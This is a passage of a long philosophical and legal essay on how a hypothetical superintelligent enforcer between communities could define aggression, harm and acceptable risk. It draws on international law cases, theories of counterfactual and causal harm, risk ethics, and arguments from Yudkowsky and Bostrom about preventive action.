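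Suppose A trains and pays a militia of exiles from B but deliberately gives it no orders. An enforcer that could follow every conversation would have the evidence the Court repeatedly complained it lacked. A would still be cleared under the effective-control test, because it gave no orders. Under that test, a backer who suspects that his militia will commit a massacre has a reason not to ask about its plans. The overall-control test removes this incentive, but it also holds A responsible for crimes it neither ordered nor wanted.

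The enforcer could avoid part of this choice. Arming the militia is already an unlawful use of force by A, whoever is responsible for what the militia does next, so the enforcer could stop the rifles at the border. It would need a test of control only to decide what A owes for killings the enforcer failed to prevent.

### Article 8 bis

Resolution 3314 concerns states, but the International Criminal Court tries individuals. *The crime of aggression* (2010), adopted at the Review Conference in Kampala, added a crime of aggression to the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty. Under the new Article 8 bis, a person commits the crime by planning, preparing, initiating or executing an act of aggression while in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action. The act must also be a "manifest" violation of the UN Charter by its character, gravity and scale.

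The Kampala conference copied the general definition of an act of aggression and the list of such acts from Resolution 3314. It left out the rule about first use and the sentence that allows additions to the list. But it wrote that the listed acts qualify "in accordance with" the resolution, so lawyers can still argue about whether the list is closed.

The leadership requirement excludes the soldiers who carry out an invasion. It depends on actual power over the state. A preacher who holds no office but whose orders A's generals obey could be guilty, while a merchant who only pays for the militia would probably not be. Ukraine's criminal code has no such requirement for its crime of waging aggressive war, and Ukrainian courts used to convict ordinary fighters of it. In February 2024 the Grand Chamber of Ukraine's Supreme Court narrowed the crime to people able to control or direct political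 or military action.

The conference also adopted instructions for deciding when illegality is manifest. Character, gravity and scale must together justify the word "manifest", and none of them is enough alone. The judges must consider all the circumstances, including the consequences. The *Conference Room Paper on the Crime of Aggression* (2010) records that delegates were still inserting this last instruction on the day before they adopted the amendments. A leader's belief that the invasion was legal, or that it was not manifestly illegal, is no defence if he knew the facts that made it manifestly illegal.

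If A's army seized an empty hill from B without hurting anyone, this would be annexation by force, the first item on the list. But the scale would be tiny and the consequences slight, so A's leader would probably not have committed a crime. That is a reasonable way to decide whether to imprison someone, but it doesn't justify an enforcer letting A keep the hill.

The threshold of armed attack in the Nicaragua case has a similar limit. It determines when other states may go to war on a victim's behalf, and there are good reasons to set it high because any such response may start a larger war. An enforcer that could turn back a small patrol without bloodshed would have much less reason to wait for a large one. If its makers copied either threshold, they would also copy a judgment about the dangers of punishment or war that may not apply to the enforcer.

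### Who can be tried

Member states of the International Criminal Court have argued about whom it may try for aggression more recently than about what aggression is. The Kampala rules let a member state opt out of the court's jurisdiction over aggression. They also exclude crimes committed by non-members' nationals or on non-members' territory, unless the Security Council refers the case. That jurisdiction began in 2018.

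In July 2025 the members held a special session to review these rules. Their resolution, *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (ICC Assembly of States Parties, 2025), notes that 49 of 125 members had ratified the amendments and that no investigation had taken place. Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu proposed giving the court jurisdiction if either the state where the crime occurred or the state of the accused had accepted it. The proposal would have removed the opt-out and the special protection for non-members.

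Some governments replied that the opt-out was part of a hard-won compromise, according to the *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2025). Others worried that states would become bound by rules they had never ratified. Under one reading of the treaty, the change would need ratification by seven-eighths of the members, or 109 states. The Assembly postponed the proposal until another special session in 2029.

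The proposal would have left Article 8 bis unchanged. The lack of investigations is weak evidence about whether the definition works, because the court has had no power to investigate many of the wars to which it might apply. For example, it can't investigate Russia's invasion of Ukraine for aggression, because Russia isn't a member and can veto a referral by the Security Council. In June 2025, Ukraine and the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states concerned mainly with human rights, agreed to create a special tribunal solely for aggression, and they based its definition of the crime on the one from Kampala.

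### Blockades, computer code and rescues

Both texts were written with invasions of this kind in mind, but communities that study the rules will try other methods. Suppose that B lies inland and A has lawfully bought every field around it. A then locks the gate across the only road. Item (c) covers the blockade of ports or coasts by armed forces, but B has no coast and A has used no armed forces. If B sends armed men to open the road, B is the first to use armed force. The Security Council could still decide in B's favour, because it may consider all the circumstances and add to the list. Judges applying Article 8 bis would have much less room, because the Rome Statute requires them to read crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy.

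Neither text mentions cyberattacks, but item (b) covers "any weapons". A program that opens a dam and drowns a village has much the same effect as a bomb, so it should count as armed force if one borrows the Court's test of scale and effects. A program that deletes B's only record of its members and their property causes no injury or physical damage. It would be hard to call that armed force, even though it might do more than the flood to end B as a community.

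A rescue is harder because it plainly involves armed force, and the doubt is whether to condemn it. Suppose B's council begins killing a religious minority. A's army crosses the border and stops the killing, and A's missionaries arrive a week later. Article 5 of Resolution 3314 rules out any political, economic, military or other justification for aggression but, as Ferencz points out, not for armed force as such. A can argue that its rescue was not aggression, and the Security Council may agree after considering A's purposes.

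A's leader would argue under Article 8 bis that a rescue differs in character from a conquest, and that its illegality isn't manifest if respected lawyers disagree about it. The instruction to consider consequences would help him. But the conference wrote no exception for rescues, and it made "manifest" an objective test, so his good intentions would not be enough. The missionaries would make a court more suspicious, though they may have had nothing to do with the decision to invade.

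Michael Glennon, an American law professor, attacked the Kampala definition in *The Blank-Prose Crime of Aggression* while it was still a draft. He argued that strong and weak states had never agreed on when force is appropriate, and that the definition hid this disagreement. Convictions would depend on factors that the law does not specify, so leaders could not predict what would make them criminals. He thought the definition was too vague to justify imprisoning anyone, even if it could guide states.

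The usual reply is that clear cases are enough. The judges at Nuremberg and Tokyo had no agreed definition of aggression, but they could see that the unprovoked invasion of peaceful neighbours was aggression under any acceptable definition. The word "manifest" in the Kampala amendments limits the International Criminal Court to cases of roughly that kind. crimeofaggression.info's *Definition of the crime of aggression* interprets the word as covering only the most serious illegal uses of force.

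The reply is mostly convincing for a criminal court. A prosecutor who is unsure whether a rescue was aggression can decline to charge anyone, and most legal systems accept that some guilty people will go free. The enforcer can't abstain, because A's army is already at the border and doing nothing lets it through. If the enforcer permits whatever is not clearly aggression, it has to let A lock the gate and erase the register, but if it forbids whatever might be aggression, it has to block anyone who would cross the border to stop B's council from killing the minority.

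## Harm, omission and indirect causation

A ban on aggression lets A lock the gate, erase the register and stop selling medicine. A ban on harm could cover these acts, but Rothbard avoided the word "harm" because people often harm each other without wronging anyone. An enforcer told to prevent harm therefore needs a definition that separates what A does to B from B's bad luck and from A's refusal to help.

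The most widely accepted definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, says roughly that an event harms someone overall if they would be better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur. The closest world is the one that differs from ours as little as possible apart from the missing event. If A takes 40 of B's 100 sacks of grain, B has 60 but would otherwise have had 100, so A has harmed B by 40 sacks.

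The account has the advantage of not needing a list of bad conditions. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with a lottery winner who loses half the jackpot to a thief. The thief harms the winner, even though having half a jackpot is not a bad condition.

### The second thief

Now suppose that a third community, C, would have taken the same 40 sacks if A had not. B ends up with 60 either way, so under the account A did no harm. C did no harm either, because it did nothing, so the account implies that B lost 40 sacks without anyone harming it.

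Philosophers call this pre-emption. In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Ben Bradley makes it one of his two main objections to the counterfactual account. In his example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Bradley's other objection is that the account fails to distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. In the usual illustration, Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him.

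Bradley thought the rival accounts were no better. He called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with less problematic notions. The enforcer might then use a list of specific wrongs, such as theft, assault and poisoning. A list deals well with the case of the second thief, because A committed theft whatever C was planning. But it covers only the wrongs its writers thought of, and the enforcer again needs a register of who owns what to identify theft.

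Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) answers five objections to the account, and Hanna defends it against both of Bradley's. De Villiers-Botha argues that Hanna's defence fails and that the pre-emption and golf club cases expose the same flaw.

We could instead change the baseline, the situation we compare the outcome with. *What it means for an event to harm* argues for a historical baseline, the victim's condition before the event. B had 100 sacks before the theft and 60 after it, so C's plans no longer matter. But a simple before-and-after test misses the loss of things that have not yet arrived. If A burns a shipload of medicine on its way to B's sick, the sick are no worse off than they were that morning. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* rejects both the counterfactual account and its main causal rival in favour of a third, so the enforcer's makers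 would find no agreed definition to copy.

### The asteroid

Suppose an asteroid is heading for B, and A has a machine that could deflect it. A would lose 1 by using it. A doesn't use it, and B loses 50. B would have been 50 better off if A had acted, so the counterfactual account counts A's omission as a harm of 50. By the same reasoning, A harms B every day that A keeps spare grain B could have used.

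We could instead compare the outcome with a world in which A does not exist. The asteroid still lands in that world, so A has done no harm. This baseline protects A's freedom not to get involved, but it gives absurd results in other cases. If years of trade with A have made B 200 richer, A could steal 40 without harming B by this measure, because B would still be 160 better off than in a world without A.

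Or we could compare the outcome with a world in which A does its duty. If A has a duty to deflect asteroids, it has done harm of 50, and if it has no such duty, it has done none. Both answers are sensible, but someone has to list A's duties before the enforcer can calculate the harm, so a rule against doing harm would mean little more than a rule that A must do its duty.

Whether A has this duty depends partly on whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) surveys the long dispute over this question. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think doing harm is no worse, but nearly all their opponents disagree. If consequentialists are right, bombing innocent civilians is unobjectionable when it reduces the total number of deaths in a war, and failing to prevent children's deaths from malnutrition is an outrage.

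An enforcer that followed the consequentialists would make A pay 1 to save B 50, and would make A do the same for every other community in trouble. It would also let A take 40 sacks from B to feed people who needed them more. An enforcer that forbade only doing harm would allow A to let the asteroid land. Many people who accept the distinction between doing and allowing harm would still require A to help when the rescue costs so little. It is harder to say what A owes if the machine costs 20 to run.

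Philosophers also disagree about how to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Philippa Foot looked at whether the agent started the harmful sequence or kept it going, and Warren Quinn at whether the harm came from action or inaction. Suppose the machine has protected both communities for years, and A switches it off the night before the asteroid arrives. A has acted, but only by removing a barrier. On Jeff McMahan's account, it matters who provided the barrier. If B built the machine, A does harm by switching it off, but if A built it and has to keep working to run it, A may just be ceasing to help.

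Fiona Woollard develops Foot's idea with a notion of "normal presuppositions". A review, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, objects that this seems to leave out some clear cases of doing harm. Applying the notion between communities is also a problem, because A and B may not agree on what is normal.

### A default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, try to deal with Bradley's objections mathematically. They start with a causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each. For the theft, let T be 1 if A takes the grain and 0 if it doesn't, let S be 1 if C takes it and 0 if it doesn't, and let O be the number of sacks B has left:

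S = 1 − T

O = 60 if T or S is 1, and 100 if both are 0

A took the grain (T = 1), C took nothing (S = 0), and B was left with 60 sacks (O = 60). The ordinary test for a cause is to change T to 0 and see what follows. C would then have taken the grain (S = 1) and B would still have 60 sacks, so A's theft seems to have caused nothing. Beckers and colleagues use a more flexible test, which lets us hold other variables at their actual values while we change T. If we hold S at its actual value of 0, changing T to 0 raises O to 100. A's taking the grain, rather than leaving it, therefore caused B to have 60 sacks rather than 100.

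Their definition of harm adds a default utility, d, which is a level of well-being that serves as the baseline. An event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- H1: the outcome is worse for them than d.
- H2: the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

It strictly harms them if it also meets a third:

- H3: the outcome is no better for them than what would really have happened under that alternative.

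Suppose each sack is worth one unit of utility and the default, d, is 100. B's 60 sacks are below the default, A's theft caused B to have 60 rather than 100, and B would have had at least 60 without the theft. A has therefore strictly harmed B, and the existence of a second thief does not excuse A.

If C would have taken 70 sacks, H3 fails, because B's 60 sacks are better than the 30 it would otherwise have had. A has then harmed B, but not strictly. Beckers and colleagues think that someone in this position can sensibly argue that the harm was justified. Their example is a self-driving car that steers into a fence to avoid a worse crash. The argument is much weaker for A, which only wanted the grain. If the framework rules forbade only strict harm, A could rob B whenever another neighbour would otherwise have taken more.

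The equations don't determine the default, d. Suppose that B stole 40 of its 100 sacks from A last year. A will say that d should be 60, in which case H1 fails and A has harmed nobody. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people can disagree about the default, and give no general method for choosing it. In their example, Robin's default is to receive no golf clubs from Batman, but it is a set of clubs if he is Batman's long-serving caddy and has received one every season. Withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in European countries where he can't.

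The moral judgment therefore lies in choosing the default. An enforcer could work out everything else in the theft case and still need someone to tell it whether B was entitled to 100 sacks or to 60.

### A default action

Richens and colleagues put the baseline in a different place. They compare what an agent did with a default action, and they write the harm as:

h = Σ P(y\* | what happened) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

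Here y is the actual outcome, y\* is an outcome the default action might have produced, and U is the victim's utility. For each possible y\*, we calculate how much better off the victim would have been, counting zero if they would have been no better off, and multiply by the probability of y\* given everything we know. The harm is the sum of these products.

The measure separates cases that look the same in ordinary statistics. Suppose a disease kills half its untreated patients, and there are two treatments. The first cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Under either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive. Compared with no treatment, the first does no harm. The second kills 20 per cent of patients, half of whom would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1 deaths per patient.

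If the default action in the theft case is that A leaves the grain alone, C takes it instead and B still has 60 sacks, so the total harm is zero. But Richens and colleagues also allow us to leave out chosen causal paths. If we ignore the effect of A's theft on C and assume that C still takes nothing, B would have had 100 sacks, so the direct harm is 40.

Richens and colleagues give two cases to show why someone has to choose between direct harm and total harm as measures. In the first, Alice steals a dollar from Bob just before Eve, a better thief, can steal two. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to free him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Most people think Alice harmed Bob by stealing from him but not by shooting him, yet the same equations describe both cases. Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft and total harm for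 the shooting, because Alice shot Bob to stop Eve from torturing him.

Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who is free to choose the paths can tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply with cases that Beckers and colleagues' definition gets wrong. In one, an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. The definition lets us hold the second sharpshooter's behaviour fixed, so the officer's decision counts as a cause of death and as a harm, even though no rescue could have succeeded.

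In another of their cases, a third party makes up the loss. Suppose A steals 40 sacks from B, and a neighbour gives B 40 to replace them. B is back at its default of 100, so H1 fails and A has done no harm under this definition. A could keep stealing from B without counting as harming it, as long as the neighbour kept replacing the sacks.

Default actions also handle a variant of the asteroid example better than a default utility does. Suppose C threw the asteroid at B, and A could have deflected it. For C's act to count as harm, B's default utility must be higher than its utility after the impact. But then A also meets the conditions for harming B. With default actions, we can assign "do not throw" to C and "leave the machine off" to A, so that only C has done harm. We can also assign "deflect" to A, in which case A has done harm of 50. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default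 action to whoever asks the question.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also defines the harm of an AI's decision relative to a baseline decision, and shows that outsiders can infer approximately how much harm the AI believes it is doing. This could help people check an enforcer, provided they had agreed on the baseline.

### Small shares, lost customers and other people's choices

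The second thief and the asteroid involve one or two agents and an obvious loss. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button. Each press increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, but together the presses cause agony.

Suppose a thousand households in A draw water from a river that drives B's mill, and the mill stops. The river is now so low that the mill would not restart if one household stopped drawing water. The counterfactual account therefore implies that each household has done no harm, and that their individual harms add up to zero. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. This seems right, but the enforcer must then decide which acts belong to the set, and B's own households may also draw from the river.

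The harm from competition, by contrast, is easy to measure. If A's farmers undersell B's in C's market and B's farmers lose 40, the harm on the counterfactual account is the same as in the theft. A default utility helps only if someone sets it correctly. Robin could expect his clubs because he had received them every year, but B's farmers had also sold their grain in C every year. To permit competition, the enforcer needs a rule that nobody is entitled to keep a customer, however long they have traded together. Market economies mostly accept this, but B may give each family a trade for life.

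Other harms depend on somebody's free choice. Suppose A publishes a pamphlet against private granaries, and a reader in B burns one down. The fire would not have happened without the pamphlet. If the enforcer ignores any harm that depends on another agent's decision, it clears A, but it would also have to clear A for hiring the arsonist. If it counts all such harms, A must answer for whatever its readers do because of the pamphlet.

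Common-law courts have often taken a middle course, holding that another person's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the chain of causation. If the enforcer followed them, it would have to decide whether the reader acted freely, which depends on what counts as coercion and manipulation. For hired men and militias, it would also need a test of control like those in the Nicaragua and Tadić cases.

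### Trail Smelter and the climate opinion

Courts have had to decide such cases without a general definition of harm. In the best-known early example, fumes from a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the American border, blew down the Columbia valley into Washington state. Canada paid $350,000 for damage done before 1932 and agreed to let three arbitrators decide the rest. Their award appears in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941).

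In 1938 the arbitrators awarded the United States $78,000 for damage to land and timber since 1932. They could not tell how much of the forest's failure to regrow was due to fumes and how much to fires and logging, partly because neither government had surveyed the timber at the start of 1932. They also refused compensation for trade that local businesses had lost because fumes had made their customers poorer, ruling that such damage, "even if proved", was too indirect and remote.

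In 1941 the Trail Smelter tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the case is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It also put the smelter under permanent controls.

The arbitrators admitted that the real difficulty is often deciding what counts as an injurious act. They cited a Swiss case in which the canton of Soleure complained of a shooting range across its border in Argovia. The Swiss court held that Soleure could not demand the removal of all danger, and that a range near a border needed no more precautions than one in the interior. The enforcer can use the same baseline, judging how community A treats community B by how A treats its own people. This baseline works badly if A's people enjoy smoke that B's people can't bear.

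The International Court of Justice addressed the problem of many small contributions in July 2025, in an advisory opinion on climate change requested by the UN General Assembly. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) counts it as the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's history. According to the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and an activity can fall under this duty even if its own effect is insignificant. Under that reasoning, A could not defend a thousand chimneys by arguing that each one makes no difference.

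The Court required due diligence, which obliges a state to use the means at its disposal to stop activities under its control from causing significant harm. It did not forbid emissions as such. How much a state must do depends on its abilities, the available science and technology, and how likely and serious the harm is. A state that fails to regulate private companies can be responsible for its own omission, without proof that the companies acted on its behalf. This is much stricter on states than the effective control test in the Nicaragua case.

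A state can break this duty even if no one proves that it caused damage. But a victim who seeks compensation must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the loss. The Court rejected both the argument by some states that this link is impossible to prove for climate change and the argument by others that it should be presumed. It separated the question of whether climate change caused an event such as a flood, which science can often answer, from the question of how much of the damage is due to a particular state. Foster (2025), a law professor at Auckland, says the Court sketched a way to prove causation.

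The Court's approach to omissions avoids some of the trouble with the asteroid. A state must control dangers that arise from activities in its territory or under its control. The asteroid is not such a danger, so this duty would not require A to deflect it. If A's miners had knocked the asteroid loose, A would have to use its machine, and a cost of 1 would hardly excuse it from doing so. But drawing this boundary means deciding whom A must protect from what, and some people will think A behaved abominably whether or not its miners knocked the asteroid loose.

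### What better prediction would settle

A superintelligence could answer many of the factual questions in these cases. It might know whether C was going to rob B, how many firs the fumes had killed, and how much of a flood was due to A's chimneys. The arbitrators in the Trail case would have welcomed such evidence about the trees, but evidence would not have helped the local businesses, because the arbitrators would have refused to compensate their losses "even if proved".

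Better prediction also makes it harder to decide which distant harms to count. Woollard and colleagues, in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, discuss the worry that ordinary behaviour leads to unforeseeable harms in the distant future. One reply is that it is just as likely to lead to unforeseeable benefits. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill answer that doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm, so the benefits do not simply cancel the harms. A carter in A who stops to mend a wheel may change who meets whom on the road, and so who dies in an accident decades later. Nobody can blame him, because he could not have known. An enforcer that could foresee even some of these deaths would need a rule about which ones to ignore.

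The enforcer's presence also changes the comparison. If A had left B's grain alone, the enforcer would have stopped C from stealing it, and B would still have 100 sacks. On the simple counterfactual account, A therefore did 40 sacks of harm after all. But the enforcer would not have stopped C from winning the same 40 sacks by fair competition. If C was about to do that, A's robbery again leaves B no worse off than B would otherwise have been.

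On the counterfactual account, the enforcer also does harm by inaction whenever it fails to prevent a harm it could have prevented. Richens and colleagues quote Isaac Asimov's fictional law that forbids robots both to harm humanity and to let it suffer harm by doing nothing. A similar law covering each community would require the enforcer to deflect the asteroid, but it might also require it to protect B's farmers from cheaper grain and B's council from A's pamphlets. If the enforcer's makers set its default action to intervening only against violations, it would let the asteroid land unless the framework rules made deflecting it somebody's duty.

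## Risk and preventive enforcement

Most dangers between communities are less certain than the asteroid that was going to hit B. A might build a reactor upwind of B, or a laboratory that could make either vaccines or plagues, and in most years nothing would go wrong. An enforcer that waits for harm may be too late to stop it, but one that acts sooner will stop many people who would never have hurt anyone.

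### When nothing happens

A man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the neighbour sleeps on. On the counterfactual account there was no harm, because the neighbour is no worse off than he would otherwise have been. Smith argues in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that the gunman still violated his neighbour's rights. No amount of enjoyment could justify what the gunman did, anyone could rightly have used force to stop him, and a court could fairly punish him for it.

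The philosopher John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk wrongs people by taking away options. If someone hides traps in a field, a walker who misses them all has still lost the option of crossing it safely. Critics such as Thomas Rowe reply that a risk that never materialises has not interfered with the victim's life, and that the gun did not disrupt any plans the sleeping neighbour had. Smith leaves this dispute aside, because calling risk a harm doesn't tell us how much of it people must put up with.

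People must put up with some risk from their neighbours, since even making toast carries a tiny chance of burning down the house next door. Forbidding only risks above a threshold, say a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, would permit some acts that should be forbidden. A gunman could pick at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, and fire at someone while staying below the limit. A threshold also gives people a reason to spread a risk around. In an example that Smith takes from David McCarthy, someone can dump poison in a pond, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming the one neighbour who shares it, or in a river, with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of harming each of a million people downstream. A threshold between those figures would rule out only the pond, even though the chance that the river harms at least one person is about 63 per cent if the risks are independent.

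McCarthy concludes that every risk infringes somebody's rights, but that a good enough reason can make it permissible. Smith replies that rights would count for very little if someone's wish to make toast could outweigh them. He proposes a second measure of risk, based on how much explanation the harm would need if it happened. If someone fires a revolver holding one bullet at a neighbour and kills him, the death needs no further explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If making toast kills the neighbour, something else must have gone wrong, such as faulty wiring, a gas leak, or nobody being awake to raise the alarm. Smith thinks people have a right not to face harms that would be a normal result of someone else's actions, however improbable those harms are.

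This prohibits the gunman's act and permits the toast, but A's engineers could also use it to defend their reactor easily. An explosion would need a special explanation, so the reactor might count as low-risk even if one in a hundred of its type exploded. Smith allows that people might also have a right against highly probable harms. That right could cover the reactor, but somebody would again have to choose a probability threshold.

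### Paying for a crossing

In his chapter on risk, Nozick first asks the more general question of why we should forbid anyone to cross another person's boundary if he pays full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off. One of his answers is that this would let the person who crosses the boundary keep all the gain from the exchange. Suppose B would sell a hill for 100 and A would pay up to 300. If they bargain, the price will fall somewhere in between. If A may seize the hill and pay 100 afterwards, A keeps the whole gain of 200.

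Nozick's other main argument against allowing all boundary crossings with compensation is that some cause fear. If a stranger says that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will spend the month afraid. So will many people whose arms he never breaks, and nobody will compensate them. Few people would be as frightened to hear that someone might take their car and pay for it in full. Nozick would therefore forbid crossings that frighten people. He would allow some others, with compensation, when asking first is impossible or far too expensive.

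Nozick admits that people who grew up with random assaults might learn to tolerate them. If A's raids went on long enough for B's people to stop dreading them, the argument from fear would no longer give a reason to forbid the raids.

Nozick finds no principled threshold for risk. In the natural rights tradition, stealing a pin violates its owner's rights, so it is hard to say that a small enough expected harm doesn't count. He asks instead who should pay for safety. A man with epilepsy might drive all his life without hurting anyone. Others may forbid him to drive, but Nozick says they must compensate him for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. They owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, because Russian roulette, unlike driving, isn't an important part of most people's lives.

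Nozick recognizes a difficulty here, which is that any act fits many descriptions. Playing Russian roulette, for example, can also be described as having fun. If the enforcer closes A's reactor to protect B, we can say it has stopped A from "heating homes", which everyone does, or from "running an experimental reactor", which hardly anyone does. B owes A fuel as compensation under the first description, but may owe nothing under the second.

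Nozick uses this principle of compensation to justify a state that forbids people to enforce their own rights by risky methods. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) argues that the justification fails at every step. The enforcer's makers could still use the principle without the rest of Nozick's argument, because it gives people a reason not to demand bans carelessly. For example, B would be less likely to call A's reactor intolerable if B had to heat A's houses once the reactor closed.

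### Acceptable risks

Engineers and regulators need numerical limits for risk and have chosen some. According to Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the most common proposals treat a risk of death as too small to worry about below 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, and proposed limits above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. Hansson stresses that these levels are not acceptable just because people accept them. Such risks are also far too small to observe. Even sensitive population studies can miss an increase of 1 in 100 in the lifetime risk of a common fatal disease, so a community could exceed a limit of 1 in 100,000 a thousandfold without the extra deaths showing up in the statistics.

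The usual moral theories don't supply a limit on risk. One approach is to choose the option with the fewest expected deaths. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a factory. A repairman who goes in faces a 90 per cent chance of dying. If the factory releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, which makes ten expected deaths. Minimising expected deaths means sending the repairman, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him because it is unfair to him. Requiring everyone's consent works no better, since each person could then veto his neighbours' cars and coal fires.

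His own criterion is that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but this right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger each other, but they all benefit from being able to drive. The criterion is attractive within one society, but it would forbid many activities between communities. If B has given up engines and electricity, it gains nothing from A's reactor and imposes no comparable risk in return. A would have to offer B some other advantage, such as medicine, and B might not want that either.

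An enforcer that lasts for thousands of years also has to ask how a limit adds up. Suppose it tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that would destroy every community. Over 10,000 years, the chance of at least one such disaster is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

If a community runs a constant 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 years is about 63 per cent. To keep that chance to 1 per cent, the enforcer could tolerate a yearly risk of only about 1 in 1,000,000. If 10,000 communities each run the 1 in 10,000 risk independently, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent in a single year.

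### The case for acting early

Yudkowsky used a similar argument for his Sysop. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a scenario in which each new superhuman AI founds its own community with its own idea of friendliness. Most are good, a few want only to be left alone to do evil inside their communities, and eventually one is an aggressor. Yudkowsky compares this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If attack is stronger than defence, the aggressor overruns everyone whom an existing superintelligence doesn't already protect. If defence is stronger, the aggressor fails, but no outsider can stop a community from torturing its own members. Yudkowsky says he would no longer have his reason for expecting a Sysop if somebody showed that these dangers were unreal or that a Sysop wouldn't help.

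The argument depends on whether a long enough series of AI projects is certain to produce an aggressor, as drawing every card from a pack is certain to turn up the ace of spades. If each project has a 1 per cent chance of producing an aggressor, 300 independent projects have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one. But if builders learn from each other, so that each project is half as dangerous as the one before, the total chance never exceeds 2 per cent, however many projects there are. Falling costs could instead make later projects more dangerous by letting less careful people build such systems.

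The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalises the worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most so far have been white (good) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

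Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and the world can't reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that somebody will use a destructive technology if it is available. Stopping every such person might take constant surveillance of the whole population, which Bostrom acknowledges could itself support a tyranny.

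An enforcer would supply the policing and cooperation that Bostrom finds missing, but that doesn't mean it must act early against every weapon. If it could stop any explosion the instant it began, community A could stockpile bombs without making community B less safe. The case for early action is strongest where the enforcer might not be able to stop the harm in time, as with a plague that spreads for weeks before anyone falls ill, or where a community might build something able to defeat the enforcer.

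### False alarms

To act early, the enforcer needs a way to tell who is dangerous. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 communities are secretly building a weapon, and a test detects 99 per cent of those that are and wrongly accuses only 1 per cent of those that aren't. The expected results are:

| | Communities | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Building a weapon | 10 | 9.9 |
| Not building one | 9,990 | 99.9 |
| Total | 10,000 | 109.8 |

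The test flags about 110 communities, but only about 10 of them are guilty. An enforcer that destroyed every flagged laboratory would be wrong ten times out of eleven, even though the test is very accurate by medical standards.

A second test on the flagged communities would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first test's, leaving about 10 guilty communities and 1 innocent one. But if the first test flags a fertiliser plant as a bomb factory, the second probably will too. A superintelligence could surely build a better test, but even a perfect test for weapons would not show whether a community would ever use them, because its members may not have decided.

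### Imminence and preventive war

International lawyers have usually dealt with this uncertainty by requiring the threatened party to wait. In December 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River into New York and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain's envoy accepted the test and claimed the raid had met it. Webster's test became the classic standard for anticipatory self-defence, though governments still disagree about how strictly it binds them.

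The standard is hard on a weak state, which may no longer be able to defend itself by the time an attack is imminent. It would be easier on a powerful and very fast enforcer, which may still be able to stop an attack at the last moment.

Michael Walzer thinks Webster's test is too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he allows a state to strike first when its enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and when waiting would be much more dangerous than fighting. He thinks Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 met these conditions. He rejects wars fought only to stop a neighbour from growing stronger, since states gain and lose strength all the time without attacking anyone.

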